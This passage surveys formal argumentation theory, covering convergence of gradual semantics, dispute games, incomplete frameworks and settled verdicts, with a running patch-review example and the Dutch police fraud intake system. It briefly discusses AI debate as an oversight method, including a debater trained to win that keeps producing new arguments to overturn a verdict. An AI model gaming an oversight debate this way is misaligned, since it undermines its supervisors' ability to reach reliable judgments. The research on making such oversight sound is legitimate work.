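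The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Potyka shows that it cannot be relaxed much. On the graph with two self-attacking arguments, now with base strengths 0.9 and 0.1, DF-QuAD soon swings between almost (1, 0) and almost (0, 1). The continuous version settles at about 0.64 and 0.36. Potyka knew of no graph on which the continuous version fails to converge, but had no proof that it always converges.

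Few debates would contain arguments that attack themselves and support each other, but the same problem arises in a more ordinary graph. Suppose each side has two arguments, each attacking both of the opponent's, and all four have a base strength of 0.9. Under simultaneous DF-QuAD updates, all four strengths drop to 0.009, rise to 0.88, drop to 0.012 and keep oscillating.

Mossakowski and Neuhaus proposed other rules that guarantee convergence on every graph by counting only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter and restricting their influence. Potyka objects that these rules are not open-minded. Under an open-minded rule, enough evidence can bring a strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. If ten arguments of strength 0.9 attack a claim of base strength 0.9, quadratic energy reduces the claim to about 0.01. One of the always-convergent rules leaves it at 0.862, and would do the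 same with a hundred attackers. That rule can't move any strength by more than 0.25, so a claim that starts above 0.75 stays above 0.5, and its verdict is stable only because the debate can't change it.

Convergence is easier to guarantee on graphs with only attacks. *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics* (2022) describes a class of rules that always converge on such graphs. One is the h-categorizer, which divides an argument's base strength by one plus the total strength of its attackers. But if D and E both have base strength 1, it gives each a strength of 0.618, so a judge who accepts arguments above 0.5 would accept two statements that contradict each other.

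More recent rules have similar limits. Alfano and colleagues use a parameter $\gamma$ to set how much attackers and supporters count relative to base strength. If no argument has more than $d$ attackers and supporters, they guarantee convergence for $\gamma$ below $1/d$ in one version of their rule and below $2/(3d)$ in another. At $\gamma = 1$, which gives base strength and the other arguments equal weight, they found a graph whose strengths oscillate forever. Yet at that setting their rules converged on at least 95% of 3,000 test graphs, so failure seems uncommon in practice.

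Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) also prove in *GRASP* that a rule for ranking arguments in debates converges, provided that attacks and defences have little enough influence. With the attack setting from their experiments, the theorem requires the attacks on any one argument to total no more than 1/4. Their debates had 20 or 40 arguments, with a possible attack between every pair, so the theorem gives little assurance that the rule converges in those debates.

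### Who sets the base strengths

Anyone can recompute the result once the graph and the base strengths are fixed, but in recent systems a language model usually supplies the base strengths. In ARGORA, the model that coordinates the discussion scores every argument. In Qnt-Arg, a model scores the generated arguments, and the main claim starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at a model's estimate of how likely it is to be true.

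That starting value can matter more than the debate. If the model gives A a base strength of 0.9 and every other argument in the patch debate has 0.5, A ends at 0.5625 and passes, although D is unanswered and all of Dung's semantics reject A. By contrast, if A starts at 0.5, raising D's base strength from 0 to 1 only lowers A's final strength from 0.375 to 0.25. The damping that makes late rebuttals less disruptive also weakens those that are correct and decisive. Whether the lock is really released early should decide the case, but the formula gives it little weight.

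In other graphs, the verdict depends on a difference of 0.01 in base strength, which is more precision than a language model's scores can be expected to have. Under the continuous version of DF-QuAD, the four arguments that attack across sides all settle at about 0.36 when every base strength is 0.9. If the coder's two arguments have a base strength of 0.91 instead, they settle at about 0.89 and the reviewer's two at about 0.01.

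Han and colleagues found that Qnt-Arg became less accurate when they replaced the model's estimate of the main claim with a neutral 0.5. So part of the system's accuracy comes from the model's initial opinion rather than from the arguments, which is a drawback if the debate is meant to check that opinion.

Asking a model for narrower judgments may help. Misra and colleagues first had six language models rank the arguments in each debate directly. The models then scored how strongly each argument attacks each of the others, and a formula produced the ranking. Average agreement between models rose from 0.31–0.34 with the first method to about 0.62 with the second, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. But agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, and the resulting scores did not correlate with how convincing people found the arguments.

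A judge who distrusts the base strengths can still calculate the values at which the verdict would change. With the other base strengths at 0.5, A passes only if its own is at least 0.8, so the judge has to decide whether passing all the tests makes a patch that credible before any objections.

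## Rules of dispute that yield the right winner

The two sides in a debate build the graph of arguments move by move, and a side that runs out of replies loses. Whether that is the right result depends on the rules, such as who may repeat an argument and who may return to an earlier point. Logicians have designed games whose outcomes provably match Dung's semantics, including one for the grounded extension and one for credulous acceptance.

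### The grounded game

The grounded game works like the pebble game of Bowers and colleagues, in which a player who can't move loses. A proponent states an argument, then an opponent and the proponent take turns attacking each other's last argument. The one added rule is that the proponent, unlike the opponent, may not repeat its own arguments.

The patch debate's disagreement about the lock shows the effect of this asymmetry. The proponent opens with D ("the lock is released early on errors") and the opponent answers with E ("the lock is held until the write finishes, even on errors"). Only D attacks E, and the proponent may not repeat D, so the proponent loses. Opening with E would fail in the same way. This is the right result because the grounded extension contains neither argument. If the ban applied to the opponent instead, the proponent could answer E with D again, the opponent would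 have no reply, and whichever argument came first would win.

Without a ban on the proponent repeating its arguments, the dispute would never end. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) states the game in this simpler form. The proponent still doesn't win, because winning means leaving the opponent without a move. With the ban, a proponent in a framework of $n$ arguments has at most $n$ moves, so every dispute ends within $2n$ moves.

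The ban on repetition never makes the proponent lose a dispute it should win. Prakken (2001) points out in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* that an opponent who had a reply to an argument the first time will have one the second time too. The grounded extension is built in stages, and arguments from earlier stages attack all the attackers of any argument added later. The proponent can therefore always reply with an argument from an earlier stage than its previous one. If it does, it never repeats an argument and eventually reaches one that has no attackers. Frtús (2014), in *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics*, states the underlying lemma that an argument in the grounded extension cannot depend on itself alone for its defence.

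The ban also works for longer cycles. In the example of the three reports, K attacks L, L attacks M and M attacks K. If the proponent opens with K, the only possible continuation is M, L, K, M, L. The proponent could then reply only with K, which it has already used, so it loses after six statements.

Prakken's 2001 version of the game also requires the proponent's reply to attack the opponent's last argument without being attacked by it in return. This rule settles the deadlock between D and E without banning repetition, but it does not resolve the case of the three reports, where every attack goes one way.

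Schweimeier and Schroeder prove in *Well-Founded Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* that, for a class of logic programs, the restriction doesn't change which arguments are justified. Suppose the restriction stops the proponent from using an accepted argument X against Y because Y also attacks X. Since X is in the grounded extension, an argument accepted at an earlier stage attacks Y, and the proponent can use that one instead. If Y attacks this argument too, the proponent can go back further. The search has to end because Y can't attack an argument that has no attackers.

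### Winning once and being able to win every time

An argument in a finite framework belongs to the grounded extension exactly when its proponent has a winning strategy, which requires more than winning one dispute. In an example from Prakken, Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause, and Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable about technology. If each statement could receive only one reply, Paul would have won at this point. But Olga goes back to the original claim and objects that the car has a very high maximum speed, and Paul's defence of the airbag doesn't rebut that objection.

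The opposite error is also possible. Suppose Paul has two replies to the newspaper reports, and Olga can refute only one of them. If he picks that one and can't take it back, he loses a dispute he could have won.

The proponent's strategy is a plan for answering everything the opponent might say. It can be drawn as a tree that branches after each of the proponent's arguments, with one branch for every argument that attacks it and a single reply to each attack. It is a winning strategy if every branch ends with one of the proponent's arguments.

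Suppose each of the proponent's first five arguments on every line of the dispute has three attackers. A full strategy then has at least $3^5 = 243$ branches, and the transcript of one dispute shows only one of them.

### Disputes in which players can correct mistakes

Another approach is to let the players explore the alternatives within one dispute. Gerard Vreeswijk and Prakken had sketched such a game through examples. Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001), in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, gave it precise rules. A defender tries to build an admissible set containing the disputed argument, and a challenger tries to prevent this. The defender's commitments are the arguments it currently stands by, starting with the disputed argument itself. There are three kinds of move:

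- **Counter.** Either player attacks the other's last argument. The challenger may not use an argument that the defender's commitments already attack. The defender may not use one that conflicts with its commitments, or one that would complete a set it has already had to give up. Each counter by the defender adds an argument to its commitments.
- **Back up.** A challenger who can't attack the defender's last argument returns to the most recent earlier argument on the current line that it can attack in a new way. The defender keeps all its commitments.
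- **Retract.** A defender who has no reply gives up every commitment except the disputed argument and starts again. The rules record the abandoned set, so the defender can't rely on it again.

The challenger loses if it can neither counter nor back up. The defender loses if it has no reply and nothing left to retract.

Suppose the coder defends A, the claim that the patch is safe, and the reviewer has two objections:

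- B: "no test covers concurrent writes".
- F: "one slow write would freeze the whole service".

The coder has three possible replies:

- S, against B: "the service runs a single thread, so writes never overlap".
- Q, against B: "the database makes writes wait in line".
- T, against F: "other threads keep serving requests during a slow write".

S and T contradict each other, so they attack each other. The dispute below follows a worked example with the same graph from Dunne (2009), in *Formal Properties of Argumentation and Negotiation Frameworks*.

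| Move | Player | Action | Coder's commitments afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer | counters A with B | A |
| 2 | Coder | counters B with S | A, S |
| 3 | Reviewer | backs up to A and attacks it with F | A, S |
| 4 | Coder | retracts, since T conflicts with S | A |
| 5 | Reviewer | counters A with B | A |
| 6 | Coder | counters B with Q | A, Q |
| 7 | Reviewer | backs up to A and attacks it with F | A, Q |
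| 8 | Coder | counters F with T | A, Q, T |

The reviewer now has no move. S attacks T, but T also attacks S, so the reviewer cannot use S. The coder has won despite choosing the wrong reply at move 2, and its final commitments, $\{A, Q, T\}$, form an admissible set.

Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that an argument has a successful defence exactly when it is credulously accepted. When the challenger runs out of moves, the defender's commitments are conflict-free, because the rules forbid conflicting arguments. They also answer every attack, because otherwise the challenger could continue. Conversely, a defender who knows an admissible set containing the disputed argument can take every reply from that set and never has to retract.

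They also prove that all finished disputes over the same argument have the same winner, however badly the players choose their moves. Suppose the defender loses even though the disputed argument belongs to an admissible set $E$. At some point the defender must have become stuck with commitments that all belong to $E$, if only at the end, when the disputed argument was its sole commitment. Consider the first time this happened. Since $E$ is admissible, it contains a reply to the challenger's last argument that doesn't conflict with the defender's commitments. Nor can this reply complete a set that the defender had already given up, because that set would also be part of $E$, and the defender would have been stuck within $E$ earlier. So the defender wasn't stuck, which is a contradiction.

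In this game, one finished dispute settles whether an argument is credulously accepted, whereas a single win in the grounded game may only reflect a poor choice by the loser. But credulous acceptance is a weak verdict. In the original patch debate, where D and E are deadlocked, both A and B receive it. If the coder defends A, the exchange runs B, C, D, E, and the coder wins because the reviewer can't repeat D, which E attacks. If the reviewer defends B, the exchange runs C, D, and the reviewer wins because the coder can't use E, which D attacks. The result therefore depends on which claim the judge puts up for debate.

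The same game can sometimes test sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics. The test for A is a dispute over an added dummy argument whose only attacker is A. If every preferred extension is stable, A is sceptically accepted exactly when the challenger defeats the dummy. In the deadlocked patch debate, the dummy survives with the help of B and D, so A fails the test. The absence of odd cycles guarantees that the test is reliable. If some preferred extension is not stable, the test can give the wrong result. For example, if A's only attacker also attacks itself, the defender can't use that attacker to protect the dummy. The challenger then defeats the dummy, even though no preferred extension contains A.

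### How long a dispute has to be

Dunne and Bench-Capon also ask how many moves a dispute needs. For a successful defence the answer is simple. Let $\rho$ be the smallest number of arguments that must join the disputed argument to make an admissible set. Then the shortest successful defence takes exactly

$$2\rho$$

moves. The defender has to commit to at least $\rho$ further arguments, and each of these commitments answers one move by the challenger. For the patch, the smallest admissible set is $\{A, Q, T\}$, so $\rho = 2$ and the shortest defence takes four moves. The dispute in the table took eight because the coder tried S first.

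In a framework of $n$ arguments, $\rho$ is at most $n - 1$. A defender who uses only arguments from an admissible set therefore finishes within $2(n-1)$ moves, whatever the challenger does. Finding such a set may be much harder than presenting it.

Successful rebuttals can take far longer, because the challenger has to exhaust every possible defence. Dunne illustrates this with four conditions on two statements, $y$ and $z$:

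$$(y \lor z) \land (y \lor \neg z) \land (\neg y \lor z) \land (\neg y \lor \neg z)$$

No choice of truth values for $y$ and $z$ satisfies all four conditions. We can turn this into a dispute over the argument that all four can hold together. Each condition attacks this argument. The possible replies are $y$, $\neg y$, $z$ and $\neg z$, and each attacks the conditions it satisfies. A statement and its negation attack each other. To defend the disputed argument, the defender has to find truth values that satisfy every condition, so the argument is credulously accepted exactly when such values exist.

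In Dunne's example, the defender first commits to both $y$ and $z$, which leaves it unable to answer the last condition. It retracts, tries $z$ and gets stuck, then retracts, tries $y$ and gets stuck. After the defender retracts a third time, the challenger attacks with the first condition, $y \lor z$. Only $y$ or $z$ could answer it, and the defender has already failed with each. The rebuttal takes 15 moves, including three retractions, in a framework of nine arguments.

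A successful rebuttal of this kind amounts to a proof that the conditions contradict each other. Dunne and Bench-Capon show how to translate it into a proof in a Gentzen system, a standard set of rules for writing out logical proofs, without using the rule called cut. Cut lets a proof establish an intermediate result and then build on it. Everything that can be proved with cut can also be proved without it, but sometimes only at much greater length. If there are $n$ statements and $m$ conditions, then

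$$\text{shortest cut-free proof} \leq \text{shortest rebuttal} + 2n + m.$$

The logician Alasdair Urquhart had found families of formulas whose proofs grow only polynomially with $n$ if cut is allowed, but exponentially if it isn't. By the inequality, the corresponding rebuttals must grow exponentially too. Dunne and Bench-Capon conclude that there are infinitely many frameworks in which even a perfect challenger needs exponentially many moves to defeat an indefensible argument.

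The likely reason is that the challenger can't use a lemma, a general point that would rule out thousands of sets of commitments at once. It has to show that each set fails, one at a time. Dunne and Bench-Capon argue that letting the defender retract only its latest commitments, instead of starting again, wouldn't help much, because it would shorten disputes by a polynomial factor at most. They leave open which other moves would make the game more powerful.

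How much a judge can conclude from an unfinished dispute depends on the defender's skill. If the defender can find an admissible set whenever one exists, the judge can stop after $2(n-1)$ moves and reject any claim still under dispute. If the defender may have missed a good defence, an unfinished dispute is only weak evidence against the claim, and finishing it may be impractical.

### When the players have to build their arguments

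Both games assume that the arguments exist before the dispute begins. Dunne and Bench-Capon also assume that both players know the entire graph, which they consider unrealistic for independent software agents. In many disputes the players construct their arguments as they go, which creates another way for a dispute to continue forever.

*Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) uses dialogues to explain answers from databases that contain contradictions. In one example, a user asks whether Victor is a researcher. The proponent argues that Victor teaches a graduate course, so he must be a full professor and therefore a researcher. The opponent answers that Victor assists on an undergraduate course, which makes him a teaching assistant, and teaching assistants can't be researchers. The proponent replies that Victor also teaches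 that undergraduate course, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers can't be teaching assistants. The system concludes that Victor is possibly a researcher. This verdict is called credulous because the opponent could defend the contrary claim equally well.

Each argument here is a small tree of facts and rules, which the players build backwards from its conclusion and must finish before anyone attacks it. Ho and Schlobach prove that a successful dialogue never accepts a claim wrongly, but that the procedure can fail to accept a claim that it should. In a counterexample of the same form as theirs, a database records that the lock works. It also has rules that the data are consistent if the lock works, and that the lock works if the data are consistent. A player who has to support "the lock works" may derive it from "the data are consistent", derive that from "the lock works", and so on.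 The argument is never complete, although the player could have cited the recorded fact at the start.

This differs from the endless exchange between D and E, in which each argument is complete. To handle exchanges of that kind, Ho and Schlobach count a defence as successful under grounded acceptance only if its dialogue tree is finite. Under credulous acceptance, they exclude redundant repetitions, so the opponent gains nothing by repeating an attack. Neither remedy helps when a player never finishes an argument, so they also require that no chain of rules lead from a statement back to itself. This guarantees that every argument takes finitely many steps to build, but it is stricter than this example needs. A ban on using a statement to support itself within one argument would also stop the loop, and the database could keep both rules.

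### When new information arrives during a dispute

Even a player who can finish every argument may learn something during the dispute that changes the value of an earlier move. Prakken asks whether rules that work for a fixed stock of arguments still work when the stock grows during play. He defines a dispute's information base as the arguments stated so far, any the players accepted at the outset and, in some applications, any that follow from these. A player is winning if it made the last move and the other player has no legal reply from the information base.

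He then sets two requirements:

- **Soundness.** If the proponent wins, then its opening argument is provable from the information base. This means that the proponent would have a winning strategy in a game such as the grounded game if that information were fixed.
- **Fairness.** Once the opening argument becomes provable from the information base by a finite strategy, the proponent can win any continuation in which nobody adds new information.

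One could trivially satisfy both requirements by ignoring the course of the dispute and computing the winner from the information base. Prakken objects that this repeats work the players have already done and that users may find the result hard to follow. He adds that it leaves the rules of dispute with little purpose, since the players could state their arguments in any order.

A protocol that allows only one reply to each statement is unsound. Suppose a coder claims that a patch is safe, and a reviewer objects that no test covers concurrent writes. The coder answers that the new lock makes every write wait for the one before it. Both sides already accept that the service handles thousands of writes a second, so the answer reveals that the lock will bring the service to a halt. The reviewer can raise this only against the original claim, because the coder's description of the lock is correct,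 but it has already used its one reply to that claim. The coder wins, although the claim is no longer provable.

Prakken's own example has the same pattern. A proponent offers a diagnosis, then introduces a new observation to refute the opponent's counterargument, but the observation also undermines the proponent's diagnosis. If that observation had been available from the start, the opponent could have used it in its first reply.

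**An unfair protocol.** Letting players go back to earlier statements on the current line doesn't fully solve the problem. Consider this dispute:

1. Coder: "the patch is safe".
2. Reviewer, against 1: "no test covers concurrent writes".
3. Coder, against 2: "the new lock prevents them".
4. Reviewer, against 3: "the changelog records that someone removed the lock".
5. Coder, going back to 2: "the changelog records that someone added a test for concurrent writes".
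6. Reviewer, against 5: "that changelog belongs to a different version".

The reviewer's last statement (6) defeats the coder's argument about the test (5), but it also defeats the reviewer's own argument about the lock (4). Without statement 4, statement 3 stands and defeats statement 2, so the patch is safe on the information available. To win, the coder would only have to repeat statement 6 as a reply to statement 4. But the current line runs through statements 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the rules don't allow the coder to return to the earlier line that contains statement 4. The coder therefore can't win without finding new information.

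Prakken's solution is a sound and fair protocol, called the liberal protocol, that lets players reply to any earlier statement by the other side if the reply is relevant. He labels the statements made so far "in" or "out" in the usual way, and counts a move as relevant if it changes the label of the opening statement. The underlying game still determines which arguments count as valid replies.

Both failures now disappear. In the first dispute, the opening claim is in after the coder describes the lock. The reviewer may then make the new objection to the claim, because that objection puts the claim out. In the second dispute, the opening claim is out after statement 6. The coder may return to the abandoned line and reply to statement 4, because that reply puts statement 4 out and statement 3 in, which puts statement 2 out and the opening claim in.

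The relevance rule also prevents players from stalling. If the coder has given two answers to an objection and the second still stands, the reviewer can't keep attacking the first, because this would not change the label of the opening claim. Every legal move reverses the provisional result, so the player who has just moved is always ahead.

Prakken proves that any protocol of this kind is sound and fair. For soundness, suppose the proponent has won. Its opening statement is in, so each reply to it is out and has a reply from the proponent that is in. Following these replies down the tree gives a winning strategy. For fairness, suppose the proponent has a finite winning strategy. It can always make a relevant move from that strategy, even if it has played badly until then. The opponent can still attack the proponent's earlier statements outside the strategy, but there are only finitely many,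 and the proponent's moves from the strategy never bring back one that the opponent has put out. So the opponent eventually has to attack the strategy itself, and loses.

When players can reply more than once to the same statement, the debate can jump between branches, which makes it harder to follow. Prakken suggests that allowing only one reply per statement may still be appropriate when a decision is urgent, since it forces players to lead with their strongest arguments. The AI debates of Irving and colleagues, which follow a single line, are closer to this one-reply rule. A judge of such a debate would have to notice for itself when a late statement has created an objection to an early one.

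Even under the liberal protocol, fairness covers only continuations that add no new information. If the reviewer later finds the right changelog and it confirms that someone removed the lock, the reviewer can reopen the dispute and win.

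## Arguments that have not yet been made

To know whether a debater could reopen a dispute, a judge has to consider what the debaters could still say. In the patch debate, A (the claim that the patch is safe) is out because of D ("the lock is released early on errors"). But the coder may have a further reply, F ("the error path cannot be reached"). F would attack D, because what the lock does on an error doesn't matter if the error never occurs. The verdict depends on whether someone makes this argument, which nobody has done yet.

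### Possible and necessary acceptance

An incomplete framework extends Dung's graph with arguments and attacks that may or may not be present. It consists of four sets, one each for the certain arguments, the uncertain arguments, the certain attacks and the uncertain attacks. Deciding whether each uncertain element is present gives an ordinary framework, called a completion. An attack can appear in a completion only if both of its arguments do. Mailly (2020) notes in *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* that $n$ uncertain elements give at most $2^n$ completions.

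In the patch debate, F is the only uncertain element, so there are two completions:

| Completion | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| F is absent | B, D | A, C |
| F is present | A, C, F | B, D |

An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in every completion. A, B, C and D are each possibly but not necessarily accepted.

This distinction is separate from the one between credulous and sceptical acceptance, which concerns the choice among extensions within one completion. Suppose the coder had instead answered D with E ("the lock is held until the write finishes, even on errors"), so that D and E attack each other. If neither side could add anything, there would be only one completion. Under the preferred semantics, A would then be necessarily accepted if the judge is credulous, but not even possibly accepted if the judge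 is sceptical.

A judge can put off a difficult ruling by treating an attack as uncertain. Suppose the judge isn't sure that a missing test is a good enough reason to doubt the patch, and so treats B's attack on A as uncertain. F is also uncertain, so there are four completions, and A is out only in the one where B's attack counts and F is absent. If the coder makes F, the judge never has to decide how much the missing test matters.

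Sometimes a judge knows that two arguments conflict but not which prevails. Mailly represents this as an attack whose direction is uncertain, which allows three completions. When the conflict is between D and E, A is in if only E attacks D, out if only D attacks E, and undecided under the grounded semantics if each attacks the other. Two separate uncertain attacks would also allow a fourth completion, in which D and E don't conflict.

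### When no further argument can change the verdict

Mailly and Rossit define a settled verdict in terms of a universe, a finite framework containing every argument that anyone could make and all the attacks between them. Each future state of the debate contains the arguments made so far and possibly others from the universe. The verdict on an argument is settled if the argument is accepted in every future state or in none.

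To test this, they treat every argument in the universe that nobody has made yet as uncertain. The completions are then exactly the future states, so the verdict on an argument is settled if that argument is necessarily accepted or not possibly accepted. In the patch debate, A is neither while F is still to come, so the verdict on A is not settled.

Odekerken and co-authors use a finer test in *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*. They require the argument to have the same label (in, out or undecided) in every completion. The two tests give different results if E is the only argument still to come. Under the grounded semantics, A is out without E and undecided with it. The verdict is settled on Mailly and Rossit's test, because A is never accepted. It isn't settled on the finer test, because A could still change from refuted to neither refuted nor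 established. A judge who will reject any patch not shown to be safe needs only Mailly and Rossit's test.

A settled verdict can also be a deadlock. Once D and E are both on record and nothing else can arrive, A stays undecided.

### Which argument to ask for next

If the verdict isn't settled, the judge needs to know which of the missing arguments matter. An uncertain argument is relevant if the verdict depends on whether it is present, for at least one way of deciding all the other uncertain elements.

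Suppose the record contains the four arguments of the patch debate and Q ("the benchmarks show no slowdown"). Three arguments might still appear:

- F, attacking D: "the error path cannot be reached".
- G, attacking F: "a full disk triggers the error path".
- P, attacking A: "the patch slows down every read".

There are eight completions, and A is in only when F is present and G is absent. P attacks A directly, but it has no effect on whether A is in, because Q attacks P and nothing attacks Q. F is four attacks away from A, but it can determine whether A is in when G is absent.

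Odekerken's chapter in *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mumford and colleagues, 2022) defines relevance slightly differently, using the minimal sets of decisions that settle the verdict, but the result here is the same. Deciding that F is absent settles the verdict, and so does deciding that G is present. Settling it in the coder's favor requires deciding both that F is present and that G is absent. F and G are relevant because they appear in these sets, and P is irrelevant because it appears in none.

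The chapter combines the two ideas into a procedure for decisions that a person and a computer make together. The computer gives a provisional verdict and checks whether it is settled. If it isn't, the computer lists the relevant uncertainties, a human analyst investigates, and the process repeats until the verdict is settled or the analyst gives up. Adapted to a debate, this becomes a stopping rule:

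1. Label the arguments made so far.
2. If the main claim has the same label in every completion, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a relevant uncertain argument and ask the debater whom it would help to make it. If the debater makes it, add it to the record. If not, cross it off the list. Go back to step 1.

In the example, the debate might go as follows:

| Event | Label of A | Relevant arguments |
|---|---|---|
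| The reviewer has just made D | out | F, G |
| The judge asks for F, and the coder makes it | in | G |
| The judge asks for G, and the reviewer can't support it | in | none |

The judge accepts the patch and stops. If the coder had been unable to make F, the judge would have stopped after one question, with A out and without asking about G. The judge spends no time on P in either case.

While the verdict is unsettled, at least one uncertain element is relevant, so the rule always provides a next question. An unsettled verdict means that at least two completions give different verdicts. If we turn one into the other by changing one uncertain element at a time, the verdict must change at some step, and the element changed at that step is relevant. Each question removes an item from the list, so a list of $n$ arguments needs at most $n$ questions.

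This stopping rule depends on a list, unlike that of Irving and colleagues, which depends on a debater's beliefs about the judge. But it has its own assumption in step 3. An analyst who investigates a fact usually gets a final answer, while a debater who can't make F now may find it later. Crossing F off therefore means ruling that the debater has lost its chance to make it.

### The police intake system

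Mailly and Rossit took the idea of a settled verdict from a 2019 paper on online trade fraud by Bas Testerink, Daphne Odekerken and Floris Bex. As Odekerken (2024) explains in *Arguing with incomplete information*, the Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints about such fraud every year, many about fake web shops or dishonest second-hand sellers. Analysts have to decide whether each case meets the criminal code's definition of fraud, which is misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. Complainants used to fill in a rigid web form that left out much of the necessary information, so analysts often had to contact them again.

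In one of Odekerken's examples, John buys a bicycle online. The seller sends a track-and-trace code, John pays, and after three days nothing has arrived. These facts support an argument that John is a victim of fraud. But if the postal company is on strike, the bicycle may still be on its way, which is an argument against fraud. The verdict isn't settled until someone finds out whether there is a strike.

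The police put an automated intake system on their website in September 2019, and hundreds of people have used it every day since. Odekerken describes it in the 2023 volume of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues). A complainant describes the case in ordinary language, and the system extracts initial facts. It has 43 rules for building arguments, 30 facts it can ask about, and must reach a verdict on each of seven conclusions. While any verdict is unsettled, the system picks a fact relevant to at least one unsettled verdict and asks about it in a chat window. If several facts are relevant, it follows an order that experts fixed in advance, because relevance alone doesn't determine which question is best. Once all seven verdicts are settled, it ends the conversation, and the outcome helps the complainant decide whether to file a report.

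The system uses the grounded semantics because a wrong decision has serious consequences and the police wanted a system that could leave a verdict undecided. Checking exactly whether a verdict is settled can take very long (30 facts that may or may not hold give about a billion combinations), so the developers designed a fast approximation. This approximation is also cautious. It never treats an unsettled verdict as settled, but it sometimes misses a settled one, so an error can lead to an unnecessary question but never ends the conversation too soon.

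### Checking a whole case

A judge may want to know whether a debater's entire case holds together, not just whether its main claim survives. Xiong and Zhang (2025) extend relevance to this question in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*. They study which uncertain elements could change whether a given set of arguments is an extension.

The answer for a set of arguments can be settled while the answer for one of its members is still open. In the patch debate with F and G still to come, suppose the coder's case is $\{A, C\}$. This set never attacks D, so it isn't admissible in any completion. Even if F appears and defeats D, F is outside the set, so the set still doesn't defend itself. The verdict on the argument A remains open, but the coder has to include F in the case to have a chance, and $\{A, C, F\}$ is admissible exactly when F is present and G is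 absent.

Xiong and Zhang also call a decision strongly relevant to an answer if every route to that answer includes it. To establish that $\{A, C, F\}$ is admissible, the judge has to confirm both that F is present and that G is absent, so both decisions are strongly relevant to a positive answer. Either the absence of F or the presence of G is enough to establish that the set is not admissible, so neither is strongly relevant to a negative answer. A judge who hopes to confirm a case therefore has to settle every strongly relevant question, but one who suspects that the case fails can start with whichever question is easiest.

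Xiong and Zhang prove that a set's status is settled exactly when no uncertain element is relevant to it. They also found fast ways to identify the relevant elements for most of the usual semantics, a task that is much harder for single arguments. They found no fast method for the grounded semantics, which the police use. The difficulty is that a grounded extension must build up from unattacked arguments. Suppose there are only two arguments, D and E, where D certainly attacks E, and E may or may not attack D. $\{D\}$ is a complete extension in either case, since D can defend itself. But it is the grounded extension only if E doesn't attack D, so the uncertain attack is relevant under the grounded semantics but not under the complete semantics.

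### Arguments that nobody listed

All of this requires a list of the arguments that might still appear. Mailly and Rossit acknowledge that assuming a completely known universe of arguments is too strong in some settings. They suggest also allowing uncertain attacks, which helps when it is unclear how known arguments interact but not with arguments nobody has thought of.

Without a list of the arguments that could still be made, almost no verdict is settled. Suppose a debater may add a new argument against any existing one, and that the new argument may have no attackers. If A is in, the debater can put it out by adding an argument against it. If A is out or undecided, the debater can bring it in by adding an argument against each of its attackers. Under the grounded semantics, the only settled verdicts are those on arguments that attack themselves, which can never be in.

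This is a serious problem for AI debate because a system trained to win has a strong incentive to look for a new argument when every argument on the list has failed. In the example, the judge accepted the patch after the reviewer failed to support G. The reviewer might then object that a lost network connection also triggers the error path. That objection would defeat F just as G would have, which would show that the verdict had not been settled.

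The police system avoids the problem by listing the rules and possible facts from which arguments are built, instead of the arguments themselves. The rules are fixed and new facts can come only from a known set, so every possible argument is some combination of the two. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues study settled verdicts and relevance for such arguments in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*. The approach assumes that the rules cover everything that bears on the question. That is plausible for fraud, which a statute defines, but less so even for the closely related police task of identifying fraudulent web shops. Odekerken notes that no legal rules define such a shop, that analysts rely on experience, and that the makers of fake shops adapt to the methods used against them. To cover every argument about a software patch, the rules would have to describe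 every way software can fail.

A second option is to restrict what counts as a reply. The judge might accept an objection to a claim about the code only if it comes with an input on which the claim fails. Then the reviewer can't keep the debate going with vague doubts, and a demonstration that the judge can run for itself may leave nothing to dispute. But this works only if every real flaw can be shown with such an input, and some can't. A race between two writes may depend on timing that no single input reproduces. The judge also has to check that the fact supports the conclusion. If the judge confirms from the code that the lock is released early on errors, D is true, but F still defeats it by making it irrelevant. A test run in which the error occurs and two writes overlap would rule out F as well.

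The judge could also require both debaters to submit their arguments before the debate and refuse any that arrive later. Every verdict could then be settled, but only because the rule excludes new arguments. The rule assumes that capable debaters can find the important arguments in advance, although many good rebuttals only occur to debaters in response to what the other side says. If they miss an important argument, the judge has to uphold the verdict even if everyone knows it is wrong.

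Finally, a separate model could search for missing arguments and add them to the list. The resulting verdict is only as reliable as the search. If a debater is better at finding arguments than the searching model, "settled" means only that the weaker model found no more arguments. This method may still be useful for ordinary code review, where the debaters aren't trying to defeat the search, but in AI oversight the debaters are assumed to be more capable than their supervisors.

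A list of uncertain elements can also allow too many completions, because every combination of those elements normally counts as one. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (Yuste-Ginel, 2026) calls this "very limited" as a model of real disputes. Two arguments may rest on the same premise, for instance, so that either both are available or neither is. Researchers have added dependencies to incomplete frameworks to exclude impossible combinations. Omitting a dependency is much safer than omitting an argument. It adds completions that can't occur, which may make a settled verdict look unsettled and lead to extra questions, whereas omitting an argument removes completions that can occur, so the judge may stop too early.

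### Arguments withheld on purpose

An argument can also be missing because a debater withholds it. Mechanism design is a branch of game theory concerned with finding rules under which self-interested players produce a desired outcome. Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson applied it to argumentation. In their model, each debater privately knows some arguments, all reveal arguments at the same time, and the judge computes the grounded extension of the revealed arguments. The rules are strategy-proof if revealing everything is every debater's best strategy, whatever the others do.

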